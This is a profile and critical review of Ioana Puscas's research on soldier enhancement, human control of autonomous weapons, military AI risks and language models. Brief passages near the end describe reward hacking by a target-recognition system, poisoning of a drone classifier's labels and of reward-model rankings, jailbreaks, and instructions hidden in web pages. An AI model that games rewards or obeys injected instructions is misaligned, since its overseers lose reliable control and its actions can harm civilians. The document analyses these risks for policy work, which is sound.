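# Ioana Puscas: career and research on AI and international security

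## Education, career and early research on enhanced soldiers

Ioana Puscas researches artificial intelligence (AI) and international security at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, where she is a Senior Researcher in the Security and Technology Programme. Her UNIDIR staff page lists her fields as AI and autonomy, including the current multilateral talks on them, and military human enhancement. Military human enhancement is the use of biomedical or technological interventions to raise a soldier's abilities beyond what health requires. Puscas wrote about it before she joined UNIDIR.

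UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations that researches disarmament and security and promotes dialogue on them. It depends on voluntary funding. *Neurotechnology Military Domain* (UNIDIR, 2025) credits seven governments and Microsoft with supporting the programme in which Puscas works. UNIDIR (2026) describes its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as a permanent platform for AI governance in that domain.

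Some of the diplomacy Puscas follows concerns autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. States discuss these weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The group has met formally since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Her more recent work also covers confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce mistrust and miscalculation, such as sharing information or giving notice of an activity.

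### Career

Puscas has two master's degrees, one from the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies in Geneva and one from Central European University in Budapest. The note on contributors in Boothby's *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace* (2019) lists both degrees and a traineeship in the Operations Division at NATO headquarters in Brussels. Neither that note nor her staff page gives the years or subjects of her degrees. Neither mentions a doctorate, though one contributor to a 2020 volume refers to her as "Dr".

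From NATO she went to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), an international foundation that trains officials and publishes policy research. The Swiss government supports it and 55 member states govern it, according to the institutional note in Jolivet's *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare* (2025). Puscas was a Research Officer there when Boothby's book went to press. She had the same title in de Boisboissel and Revue's *Enhancing soldiers* (2020), the proceedings of a symposium held in Paris on 16 October 2019. Her UNIDIR page gives her last GCSP title as Senior Research Officer, so she must have been promoted after the symposium paper.

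Neither biography gives the exact date of her move to UNIDIR, but it came between the Paris proceedings and July 2022. By then she was a Researcher at the institute and publishing on the interfaces of autonomous weapons. She published a report on the risks of military AI in 2023 and a primer on large language models in 2024. By November 2024 she was a Senior Researcher, and UNIDIR's programme page, *Security and Technology*, still listed her in that post in August 2026.

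She kept some connection to the earlier subject. UNIDIR thanked her for commenting on drafts of its 2025 study of military neurotechnology.

### Where treatment ends

Puscas set out her views on enhancement in three texts published within about two years. The longest is "Military Human Enhancement", a chapter of nearly fifty pages in Boothby's book, which she cites as a 2018 publication, though its copyright page has 2019. The chapter covers the history of enhancement, its use in sport and the workplace, and options for regulation. Among other legal questions, she considers whether enhanced soldiers could amount to a "ruse of war", a deception that the law of armed conflict permits, such as camouflage.

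Another chapter, *Military Enhancement* (Puscas, 2020), is about ethics and operations. It appears in a collection on military medical ethics, *Ethics of Medical Innovation, Experimentation, and Enhancement in Military and Humanitarian Contexts*, whose editors, Messelken and Winkler (2020), direct readers to it for a general overview of enhancement. The Paris paper is much shorter and is about how enhancement would affect the ethical codes of European armies. The research centre of the Saint-Cyr military academy and the International Society for Military Ethics in Europe organised the symposium.

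Puscas's argument depends on distinguishing treatment from enhancement. In her paper for de Boisboissel and Revue, she takes the distinction from the philosophers Eric Juengst and Daniel Moseley, who define an enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health. Juengst calls this a "moral boundary concept" because it marks where a doctor's professional obligation stops. A healthy soldier who wants faster reflexes, for example, has no medical need. By Puscas's measure, an intervention enhances people if it lifts them above the typical level for humans of the same size, age and build, or above their own unenhanced abilities.

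Those standards can lead to different conclusions. Suppose surgery gives average eyesight to a recruit who has seen badly since childhood. The surgery is a treatment if the recruit is compared with other people, but it adds a new ability if the comparison is with the recruit's own earlier sight.

The most detailed published criticism of her definition also begins with eyesight. In the Cambridge chapter, Puscas concedes that the line between therapy and enhancement is controversial but maintains that it is "unambiguously clear" in "countless" instances. She gives the example of vision, where correcting sight up to 20/20 is therapy and anything better is enhancement. The law professor Rain Liivoja responds in *Human Enhancement Technologies and the Law in War and Peace*, a 2019 review for the international law blog Opinio Juris, that 20/20 only describes what an average person sees from twenty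 feet, and that some people see better without any help. Liivoja imagines two patients, one with 20/40 vision and one with 20/20, who both have 20/10 vision after surgery, and asks whether both have had an enhancement or only the patient who started at 20/20.

This makes rules hard to write, since a single operation can both repair a deficit and raise ability above the norm. Puscas was more careful in Paris, where she wrote that the distinction is "not always clear-cut" and offered the definition as a starting point, though she did not cite Liivoja. Specialists have not settled the matter since. Trousselard, Hogenelst and van den Berg (2024) still ask whether to speak of enhancement, modification or adaptation, and the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Military. Chapter Summary* lists the difference between optimisation and enhancement as a key issue.

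### Drugs, currents and the P300 signal

Puscas draws on the historian Łukasz Kamieński to describe how armies have given soldiers stimulants for centuries. Inca warriors consumed coca leaves. Germany and Japan supplied methamphetamine on a large scale in the Second World War. In Vietnam, American forces used 225 million stimulant tablets between 1966 and 1969. A typical medical kit for a four-day mission into Laos contained six amphetamine pills, 12 tablets of one painkiller and 24 of another.

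Puscas's main example of a present-day drug is modafinil, which dates from the 1970s and promotes wakefulness. The studies she cites found that it improves pattern recognition, spatial planning and reaction time in people short of sleep, and that it sustains alertness and risk perception for up to 40 hours without rest. Military doctors have prescribed it mostly to pilots, for missions of more than eight or twelve hours. France first bought it in 1991 for the Gulf War, reportedly on the promise that it would keep troops awake for 72 hours, and the British defence ministry bought about 24,000 tablets in the six years to 2004.

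In these tests, tired pilots on modafinil performed more like rested ones, which is not obviously "above the typical level" for human beings. She counts the drug as enhancement because tiredness is not an illness, so keeping someone awake is not treatment, though many readers would consider it closer to strong coffee.

Puscas considers modafinil apparently safer than the older stimulants, with fewer side effects and less potential for abuse. Others in de Boisboissel and Revue were less comfortable with it. General Christian Thiébault recalled that he and his legionnaires took it during the Kuwait war, when it was still experimental, and that a debate about Gulf War syndrome followed some years later. His recollection does not establish that the drug harmed anyone. Marion Trousselard of the French military health service was concerned that drug developers test modafinil's efficacy on patients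 with sleep disorders and its safety in everyday conditions. Stress changes both how the body processes a drug and how the brain responds to it, so a dose that is safe in a clinic may be risky in combat. One of the studies behind Puscas's account did use military helicopter pilots, which partly addresses this concern, but combat involves other stresses besides prolonged sleep loss.

After discussing drugs, she describes transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. Trials in military settings have reported gains in memory, attention, multitasking and visual search. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has also run a programme that stimulates peripheral nerves in the hope that soldiers will learn faster and need less training. Work further from practical use includes wireless sensors smaller than a grain of rice for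 implanting in individual nerves, and a DARPA attempt to slow the body's biological processes after an injury until medical help arrives.

Her most striking example uses the P300, an electrical signal the brain produces when it recognises an object the person is looking for. Electrodes can detect the signal before the person is aware of seeing anything. In DARPA's Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System, a soldier wears an electrode cap and watches images from surrounding cameras, and the signal shows which images contain a possible threat. In tests, soldiers spotted twice as many threats with the system as with conventional field glasses.

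That result is weaker than it sounds because the comparison added a bank of cameras as well as the cap, so the doubling does not show how much the brain signal contributed. Puscas takes the figure from a 2017 article in *The Economist* and gives neither the number of participants nor the rate of false alarms. The cap is also removable, and Gérard de Boisboissel explained when introducing the symposium that the organisers had not wanted to focus on equipment that a soldier can remove or switch off, because its ethical stakes seemed minor. The P300 cap is therefore an odd fit with a definition that refers to biomedical intervention, though it suits the broader idea of coupling humans with technology that Puscas also uses.

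### Courage, medals and sacrifice

In the same paper, Puscas argues that European armies treat courage and loyalty as qualities that soldiers acquire through practice and in each other's company. She uses Aristotle's term *phronesis* for the skill of applying the right virtue at the right moment. Under the German forces' doctrine of *Innere Führung*, or inner guidance, soldiers should act ethically on their own judgement when they cannot consult a superior, and the British and French codes list comparable values. If a pill or electrical stimulation can make a soldier willing to take risks, it is unclear whether the courage is the soldier's own. Physical enhancements raise the same question, because a soldier with an implant that makes a severe wound survivable has a reason to take chances that others would not.

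Puscas uses medals as a concrete example, asking whether a soldier could be honoured for an outstanding act that an enhancement verifiably made possible. She reviews French, British and German decorations and finds that their criteria concern conduct and results. The Victoria Cross is awarded for extreme bravery and devotion, and the Bundeswehr Cross of Honour for Valour for gallantry in the face of exceptional danger. None of the decorations excludes enhanced soldiers. She expects pressure to narrow the criteria if radical enhancements arrive, but this prediction about military culture has not yet been tested.

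Puscas argues that enhanced soldiers still make sacrifices. They can die or suffer lifelong injury, and may also have accepted long-term health risks from the enhancement itself, so she calls it "unjustifiable" to conclude that courage has disappeared. She also foresees soldiers competing to volunteer for more dangerous enhancements as a new form of sacrifice.

This works well for a soldier with stronger muscles or faster healing, but less well for one who takes a drug that removes fear. On the Aristotelian account that Puscas relies on, courage means handling fear well, somewhere between rashness and cowardice, so a person who feels no fear cannot show courage even when in danger. Her 2020 chapter in *Military Enhancement* considers what would follow if stimulants, brain stimulation or implants could increase courage. It concludes that armies must introduce enhancements in a way that the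 troops regard as legitimate, because otherwise the sense of community would weaken and operations would eventually suffer.

In the Cambridge version of these worries, Puscas wrote of "irreparable damage" to the sense of community and of relations between soldiers turning "acrimonious and hostile". Liivoja found this "a tad alarmist", arguing that such conclusions assume a class of profoundly improved fighters, which did not seem likely in the short or medium term. Interest in the field has grown since then, and UNIDIR's *Neurotechnologies and their Implications for International Peace and Security* (2026) came out of a conference the institute held on the subject. But conferences are poor evidence of capability. Liivoja's scepticism about timing looks sound, as the Austrian Ministry of Defence still accepts that some enhancement technologies may not be feasible at present.

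### Would enhanced soldiers spare more lives?

Near the end of the Paris paper, Puscas considers what would follow if enhancements proved to make soldiers more effective and also more ethical, or to reduce the number of deaths. Opponents of enhancement would then find "a decisive moral case" harder to make. She reasons that an alert soldier who copes well with stress can tell civilians from combatants more reliably, especially in a city. She adds that armies already accept risks that would be unacceptable in civilian life. An intervention that speeds up reflexes but causes more errors might be tolerable for a military pilot flying solo but not for an airline pilot with hundreds of passengers.

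This conditional claim is hard to dispute, and it is modest because "harder" does not mean "impossible". But the studies that Puscas cites do not test its condition. They measure wakefulness, memory, attention and the detection of threats, and none of them counts civilians harmed or checks whether soldiers complied with the law. In the P300 test, for example, a soldier who notices twice as many threats might also mistake twice as many harmless people for threats, which could lead to deaths in a crowded street. Puscas also suggests that better odds of survival encourage risk-taking, but a bolder soldier might either wait longer before shooting or rush in.

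The Australian Army Research Centre's *Soldier enhancement* says that many advantages of enhancement are functional or strategic rather than ethical, though some, such as staying alert for long periods, may be both. To support her claim, Puscas needs evidence of ethical advantages, but most of her evidence is of functional ones.

Getting the missing evidence would require trials on soldiers, which carry their own risks. *The Ethics of Biomedical Military Research* (Erler and Müller, 2021) discusses how much weight the risk to such research subjects should carry. Even if the trials succeeded, there would still be a problem with consent. *Neuroenhancements in the Military* (Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), a pilot study of staff officers' attitudes, points out that putting mission success above individual welfare can threaten the autonomy of soldiers and military physicians. Sparing civilians,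 however many, does not answer the complaint of a soldier who cannot realistically refuse a drug. De Boisboissel would also rule out any technique that deprives soldiers of their judgement or their empathy with an opponent, whatever the military gain. So the claim weakens objections about consequences if the evidence is found, but leaves objections about consent largely unaffected.

Like Puscas, Heather Harrison Dinniss sees an ethical opportunity. Her chapter, which follows Puscas's in Boothby, describes ways technology can help soldiers comply with the law, and Liivoja agrees with her. But Puscas concludes that stricter rules are necessary to secure the benefits and limit the drawbacks, while Harrison Dinniss would first examine what existing law covers. Starting with existing law is the better approach because so little is known about which enhancements will work, although that law may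 well have the gaps Puscas expects.

Liivoja reviewed the book's treatment of enhancement favourably overall. Liivoja calls Puscas's chapter "technically rich yet highly accessible", praises its historical setting, and finds Harrison Dinniss's legal analysis solid apart from two small points about prisoners of war. Liivoja has more doubts about David Fidler's chapter on brain technologies. Fidler expects the ordinary legal review of new weapons to catch any problem with brain–computer interfaces, devices that let a person control a machine by thought. Liivoja replies that such reviews normally assess a weapon's technical characteristics and intended use. With a brain–computer interface, however, the soldier becomes part of the weapon system, performance varies from one soldier to the next, and it is unclear how many soldiers a reviewer would have to test.

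## Human control of autonomous weapons through interfaces

At UNIDIR, Puscas moved from studying soldiers' bodies to studying the controls they use. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) examines the displays, controls and alerts through which an operator monitors and directs a weapon. Delegates to the GGE on LAWS had often pointed to the human–machine interface as a safeguard because it lets a person watch what a weapon is doing and, if necessary, override it or switch it off. Puscas argues that for this to work, operators need an interface they can use well and the training to use it, and that both become harder to provide as weapons become more autonomous.

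The report reviews existing research and draws on interviews with eight experts, three of them anonymous. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, older air-defence systems and self-driving cars. Puscas explains that most research concerns automated systems, which behave predictably, and that autonomous ones are less predictable. She argues that operators may face very similar problems with both. The argument is convincing for lapses of attention, which have more to do with people than with software, but less convincing for weapons that keep learning in use, where she has to rely more on her interviews.

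### Three forms of control

Puscas starts from a classification in Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) produced jointly with SIPRI, a Swedish institute for peace research. It followed a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. The problem, as Boulanin and colleagues describe it, is that something in the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They propose three kinds of control to compensate:

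- control of the weapon's parameters, such as the types of target it may attack, how long and over what area it operates, and whether it has a fail-safe;
- control of the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping them out during the operation;
- control through human–machine interaction, which lets the user supervise the weapon and intervene.

An interface mainly serves human–machine interaction, although an operator may also use one to set the weapon's parameters. For example, a weapon that may attack only military radars might be released for one hour over a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. If a ferry carrying a similar radar sails into the area, the limits on targets and location may not protect it, and someone has to notice the ferry and call off the attack. Puscas considers interfaces critical because they let operators intervene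 when other controls fail or circumstances change unexpectedly.

The classification had already reached diplomats by April 2021, when the chair issued a summary of the GGE's 2020 discussions that lists much the same constraints. Boulanin and colleagues also urged states to focus on human obligations instead of "technological fixes", and Puscas's report partly explains why an override button alone would be such a fix.

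### What an override depends on

Puscas lists several things that good use of an interface depends on, beginning with context. Studies of reconnaissance drones found that operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it at the right place without having to manage the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Designers responded with interfaces that removed direct control of those movements. Less manual control suited this mission better, but an operator deciding whether to stop an attack needs different information and controls.

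Human-centred design tries to discover such needs by testing successive versions with users. Before this approach emerged in the 1980s, interfaces tended to show what engineers thought important. Bad displays can contribute to fatal mistakes, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for a fighter. Puscas attributes the error partly to an overcomplicated display, which made the controllers think the plane was descending towards them, and partly to their overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system.

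The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators", with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Puscas warns that designers could take this to mean that displays should be simple, and merely hide a system's complexity from its user. Operators need to observe what the weapon is doing, predict what it will do and influence it, and an override button only lets them influence it.

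Training has to teach operators how tasks are divided between them and the machine. Preliminary research on cars found that the range between partial and high automation is particularly dangerous, because drivers crash when they think the car is doing more than it is. For weapons, Puscas recommends that instructors give operators an accurate understanding of the system, including where it is most vulnerable, and update the training at suitable intervals. Without such training, operators tend to carry over habits from older equipment.

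Operators also find it difficult to decide under pressure after long periods in which nothing happens. People cannot watch a screen attentively for hours, and Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect them to. Greater reliability makes this worse, a problem the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls the "automation conundrum". If a system makes a thousand correct recommendations before its first bad one, its operator will by then have good reason to trust it and little recent practice in taking over. Designers can add alerts or ask operators to search for particular objects, but Endsley told Puscas that operators need meaningful work to do throughout. Selecting and training operators helps only up to a point, because error rates still rise with time spent on repetitive supervision.

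Systems that learn pose a further problem because the operator's understanding, the situation on the ground and the AI model all change at once. A weapon may learn differently in combat than in training, so its crew may have to fight with a system that differs from the one they trained on. Under a proposed remedy called co-adaptive guidance, the interface would show what the system has learned, prompt the operator when it needs input, and perhaps stop if someone else suddenly takes the operator's place. Puscas presents this as a research approach and gives no evidence that it works in weapons.

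She is also doubtful about explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' workings understandable to people. Some studies found that showing a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over. But explanations can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer, and they take time to read. Puscas gives the example of a screen showing an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. Is that enough to attack, and would the operator choose differently if the screen showed 13% uncertainty? Even if the figure is accurate, the operator still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the figure doesn't show why this particular target might be a mistake.

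### Ten seconds to veto

One of Puscas's examples shows how an operator with a working override can still fail to exercise control. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Under this arrangement, called "management by exception", the machine proceeds unless a person objects.

Her account gives no sign that the veto was broken, but operators needed situation awareness to use it. This has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. The Patriot's displays were confusing and at times incorrect, so operators could fail at the first level. They also lacked training in a highly complex system, which made it harder to recognise that the computer might be mistaken. They had ten seconds to assess the situation and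 decide to object. If they failed at any point, the result was the same as if they had no veto. An engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory concluded from experience with such systems that an inadequately trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system".

A clearer display would have helped, but the crews also lacked training and time, and training could not have corrected false information on the screen. Puscas covers the case in a few lines and describes the two losses together, without saying what each crew saw, so readers cannot tell from her account how much each failure contributed. Her account does show that the number of override buttons is a poor measure of control.

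### Her advice to the GGE

Puscas recommends that GGE delegates discuss human–machine interaction in much more detail, considering interface design, training, explainability and trust together. She asks them to state more clearly what they expect of human control, so that engineers know what to design for across different weapons and operations. She also suggests that they consider, with advice from technical experts, what "human–AI teaming", a common idea in the technical literature, would mean for control.

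The three recommendations are modest, since a state could accept all of them without changing any weapon. Puscas does not suggest a minimum time for a veto or a standard that crews must meet, although the Patriot case seems to support both. A single minimum time would probably suit few weapons, because defending a ship from a missile allows less time than attacking a building.

Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft sponsored the work. Puscas presented it online on 25 July 2022. A GGE session opened that day and ran until 29 July, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). UNIDIR's event notice, *Human-Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), lists German and Dutch diplomats among the speakers and invites GGE delegates, industry and civil society.

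### Control or shared agency?

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, later questioned whether "control" is the right idea. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Bode (2025) prefers to speak of agency, the ability to make choices and act. She argues that when people work with AI, agency is distributed, meaning that decisions emerge from the interaction and don't belong wholly to either the person or the AI.

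If an AI system picks ten possible targets from ten thousand, an analyst with an excellent interface and ample time can examine all ten but will never see the other 9,990. The system's designers also shaped that selection earlier, through the data and categories they used. Bode therefore criticises the habit of placing a "human in the loop" at the end of the process, where the person may provide only the appearance of control. People also tend to defer to machines, especially under stress, which further reduces human control. Networking many systems reduces it too, because improving one interface leaves the others unchanged. The person at the end may still take the blame, becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

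Puscas had already accounted for much of this. She insists that interfaces make sense only as part of a wider interaction, and describes design methods that assume humans and machines depend on each other. In a footnote she cites the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who argues that bodies such as the GGE wrongly treat technology as a tool over which users keep full agency. Puscas also anticipates the problem of blame, writing that if an AI system could explain itself perfectly, responsibility for an error might fall entirely on the operator, which would be disproportionate.

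But Puscas does not take the argument as far as Bode does. She treats words such as "teaming" and "peers" as metaphors, with humans still in charge and legally responsible. She notes that these words are hard to reconcile with the GGE's principle against attributing human qualities to these weapons, and asks the group to clarify it. Her main concern is whether operators can use the control they have, while Bode's is whether they still get to make the important choices.

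Bode is right that interface design cannot settle this by itself. The Patriot case supports her, since training and time mattered as well as the screen. Her alternative is less developed. She suggests that armed forces map their practices along a spectrum from human to machine agency, but offers no way to measure where a practice falls. Some of her remedies, such as better training, are also close to Puscas's. Her objection matters most for systems that filter information before anyone sees it. For a weapon that a crew supervises directly, the older questions about displays, attention and time remain more useful.

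### The negotiations in late 2026

States have still not agreed what human control requires. Reaching Critical Will reported in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) that the GGE was debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025. Boulanin and colleagues had treated such phrases as different expressions of a shared concern, but by 2026 the choice of words had become a large part of the dispute.

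In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft that required human judgement and control (paragraph 36) and included specific measures for putting this into practice. The ICRC (2026) supported that paragraph and another that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep paragraph 36 and either adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

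The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference that the text still required control and human judgement and specified how people exercise them. The transcript, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, also records that Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

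Some of the lost safeguards concern Puscas's subject. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), which relays an investigation by *The Washington Post*, reports that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan's report on the same investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that they removed language requiring systems to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Predictability is one of the properties that Puscas says operators need. The final text keeps part of this idea, since In den Bosch said it requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons.

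Governments also interpret the remaining wording differently. Türkiye said in a statement transcribed by the United Nations that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Puscas would accept the point about constant control, since she writes in her report that control does not depend only on the ability to take over manually. Russia went further and told the preparatory meeting that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. Each government would then largely settle for itself the question she asked the GGE to answer.

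The US Defense Department is revising its directive on autonomous weapons. Puscas quoted the interface standard from an earlier version. Tan reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and that the government had not published one by late September.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Seven countries had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. Magnus Løvold, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), writes that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed during the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty,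 but the Associated Press also describes the outcome as softened. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that one could see the glass as half empty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can still block a rule on human control.

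## Mapping the risks of AI and large language models

After her report on interfaces, Puscas wrote a broader one on how AI could make armed conflict more likely, widen it or increase tension between governments. UNIDIR published this report, *AI and International Security*, in October 2023 as the first phase of a project on confidence-building measures. In November 2024 she followed it with a primer on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and process language.

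### Six categories of risk

In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, sorted the risks of military AI into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks. In 2023 two British institutes sorted AI risks by the stage at which they arise, from design to long-term use. Puscas instead separates weaknesses in the technology, including the ways people misuse it, from AI's effects on global security.

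| Group | Category | What it covers | One of her examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI technology | Safety | Failures that nobody intends | A system that recognises ships fails when the weather changes |
| AI technology | Cybersecurity | Deliberate attacks on how a system learns or acts | Tiny changes to a 3D-printed turtle make an image classifier label it a rifle |
| AI technology | Human–machine interaction | Too much or too little trust, and poor use of a system that may be working properly | A self-driving car fails to alert its distracted safety driver before a fatal crash |
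| Global security | Miscalculation | Decisions that rest on a wrong reading of an adversary or a battlefield | A faulty system gives commanders a false picture of the fighting |
| Global security | Escalation | A conflict growing in scope or intensity, whether or not anyone intends it | Autonomous weapons fight each other too fast for people to intervene |
| Global security | Proliferation | AI helping more states or groups to obtain weapons, or spreading to them itself | Software for discovering drugs also proposes toxic molecules |

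Many safety failures occur because AI systems are brittle, working well within certain limits but breaking down outside them. Others occur because it is hard to tell a machine exactly what to do. If designers reward a target-recognition system for every military truck it detects, it may learn to circle a small area and detect the same truck repeatedly, earning rewards without finding more trucks. Puscas accepts that developers catch many such failures in training, but thinks it impractical to assume they always will.

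Attackers can also cause failures, for example by corrupting a model's data or slowing the model down until it is useless. Puscas expects attackers to keep an advantage over defenders. Attacking a model generally takes less expertise than building one, and a defence against one kind of attack can leave the model open to others. Because systems may share code, someone who learns to seize one drone might be able to seize all of them.

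On human–machine interaction, Puscas cites research by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. It suggests that people who know least about AI tend to distrust it, while those who know a little trust it too readily, and that this bias levels off among people who know a lot. If they are right, a short introductory course could make operators more likely to trust AI too much than if they had no course at all.

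### From a tampered drone to a wider war

Puscas uses short invented incidents to show how a technical fault could affect relations between states. In the most complete one, an armed drone is looking for a military convoy carrying soldiers and weapons. Someone has gained access to its classification model and subtly altered which objects in the data count as "enemy" and which as "non-enemy". The drone mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles and alerts its remote operators. The operation is moving fast and the system reports high confidence, so the operators approve the attack and the drone strikes the buses.

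Puscas expects this to escalate the conflict rapidly, possibly into military action well beyond the original targets. If a third party may have sabotaged the drone, the two sides also have more reason to mistrust each other and will find it harder to end hostilities.

The operators act on the model's error when they attack, and its confidence score is a poor reason to do so. A model trained on altered labels can give a high confidence score and still be wrong, because the score reflects how well the buses match what the model has learned, not whether someone altered the labels.

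She also describes a version in which the saboteur cannot get into the software and instead paints military insignia on civilian buses and disguises the real convoy. The drone makes a similar mistake, but this time the operators realise that someone has deceived the system. They spare the buses and switch off the recognition software, then take longer to find the convoy because they trust the system less. Puscas does not explain how they noticed the deception, which would matter to anyone designing a safeguard. They may have looked at the camera images themselves. That might have saved the buses in the other version too, since altering a model's labels does not change how a bus looks to a person.

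The step from the strike to a wider war has the least support. Armies have often killed civilians by mistake without the war spreading, and Puscas herself says that accidental wars have been relatively rare. She writes that leaders have usually looked for a way out when tensions are very high, but she is concerned that AI could act too quickly for them to find one.

Another of her examples makes the danger of speed clear. An air-defence system mistakes an unusual glare on the horizon for a missile attack. It is set to respond within eight seconds and starts launching interceptors without human approval. Early-warning systems in other states detect the launch, and those states may order counter-attacks. The example depends on other governments mistaking defensive interceptors for an attack, but Puscas does not say why they would.

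Some of the escalation she describes could happen without any malfunction. Better sensors and more precise conventional weapons could threaten a state's nuclear forces, and a state that fears losing its ability to strike back may become more willing to use nuclear weapons early. Investment in AI can also alarm an adversary before any weapon exists, especially if the adversary overestimates what the investment has achieved. These are among her more persuasive arguments because they do not depend on a chain of accidents. More reliable AI would therefore remove only some of the risks in her report, and might increase others.

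### Evidence for the chain

Puscas draws on technical and policy research, papers that states submitted to the GGE, and interviews with seven experts, one of them anonymous. Her account of the technology has the firmest basis. For example, researchers have made classifiers mistake a turtle for a rifle and a stop sign for a yield sign. Her account of how states would react relies much more on theory and hypothetical incidents. She acknowledges in her conclusion that the worst cases have not happened and remain partly "in the ambit of speculation".

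Her main military case is again the Patriot missile system, whose two mistaken shootdowns killed three people. During operational training, people had noticed that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Nobody corrected the problem or added it to the training protocols. This is hard to reconcile with her statement that the incidents were not due to a failure of the system itself. The operators, whom investigators did not find negligent, had trusted the system "without question".

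The Patriot case is good evidence that people under pressure will accept a machine's mistake, but it cannot show that such a mistake leads to conflict between states, because the aircraft were British and American and neither country had a reason to retaliate against the other.

Puscas also quotes an American standard that defines risk by an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, but she estimates neither for her six categories. She chose to leave setting priorities to later discussions. Diplomats can learn from the report how a brittle image classifier might matter to them, but not whether to worry about it more than AI in early-warning systems.

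### How she explains language models

Puscas interviewed three experts for *Large Language Models and International Security* (2024), an introduction for diplomats and policymakers. She explains that an LLM uses patterns it learned in training to calculate what is most likely to follow a prompt. After "United Nations is an", for example, the most likely continuation is "international organization". The model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and represents each one as a list of numbers.

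Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token across a vast body of text, most of it from the public internet. Its output can be inaccurate or offensive, so they then fine-tune it on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset. In one common method, people rank the LLM's answers, and a separate "reward model" learns from their rankings and supplies the feedback for training the LLM. A malicious ranker could steer the LLM towards harmful answers.

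Other weaknesses appear once the model is in use. LLMs hallucinate, producing false statements that seem plausible. Retrieving information from outside sources helps, but Puscas considers hallucination an intrinsic limitation that neither retrieval nor a larger model can entirely remove. Users can also word their requests to get around a model's safeguards, and attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. She thinks developers are extremely unlikely to eliminate all these vulnerabilities. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its output, anyone can modify the model, and their use of it becomes very hard to monitor.

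### Planning, intelligence and wargames

In 2024 Puscas judged that military uses of LLMs were "experimental or exploratory". Armed forces were interested in using them to summarise information and suggest courses of action. In one American demonstration, a company gave an LLM 60,000 pages of open-source material, including military documents, and asked about deterrence and the likely winner of a regional conflict in Asia. The model answered within seconds, with explanations. Puscas does not mention anyone checking the answer, so the demonstration shows that the model was fast but doesn't establish whether its advice was good.

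Intelligence agencies have a more obvious use for the technology because they have to read so much. An LLM can search large collections, summarise documents and help with early drafts of reports. Early systems worked on publicly or commercially available data and answered analysts' follow-up questions. In her 2023 report, Puscas asked whether officials should tell senior leaders when AI has written an intelligence report. A false statement in a fluent summary could contribute to the kind of miscalculation she described in that report.

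In a wargame, an LLM can play several competing parties and run through a scenario thousands of times. But Puscas cites a study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which LLMs tended to escalate simulated conflicts, in marked contrast to people in similar games. The models also escalated in different ways. Their tendency to escalate gives some support to her earlier concern that machines would lack the caution that has often kept leaders out of war.

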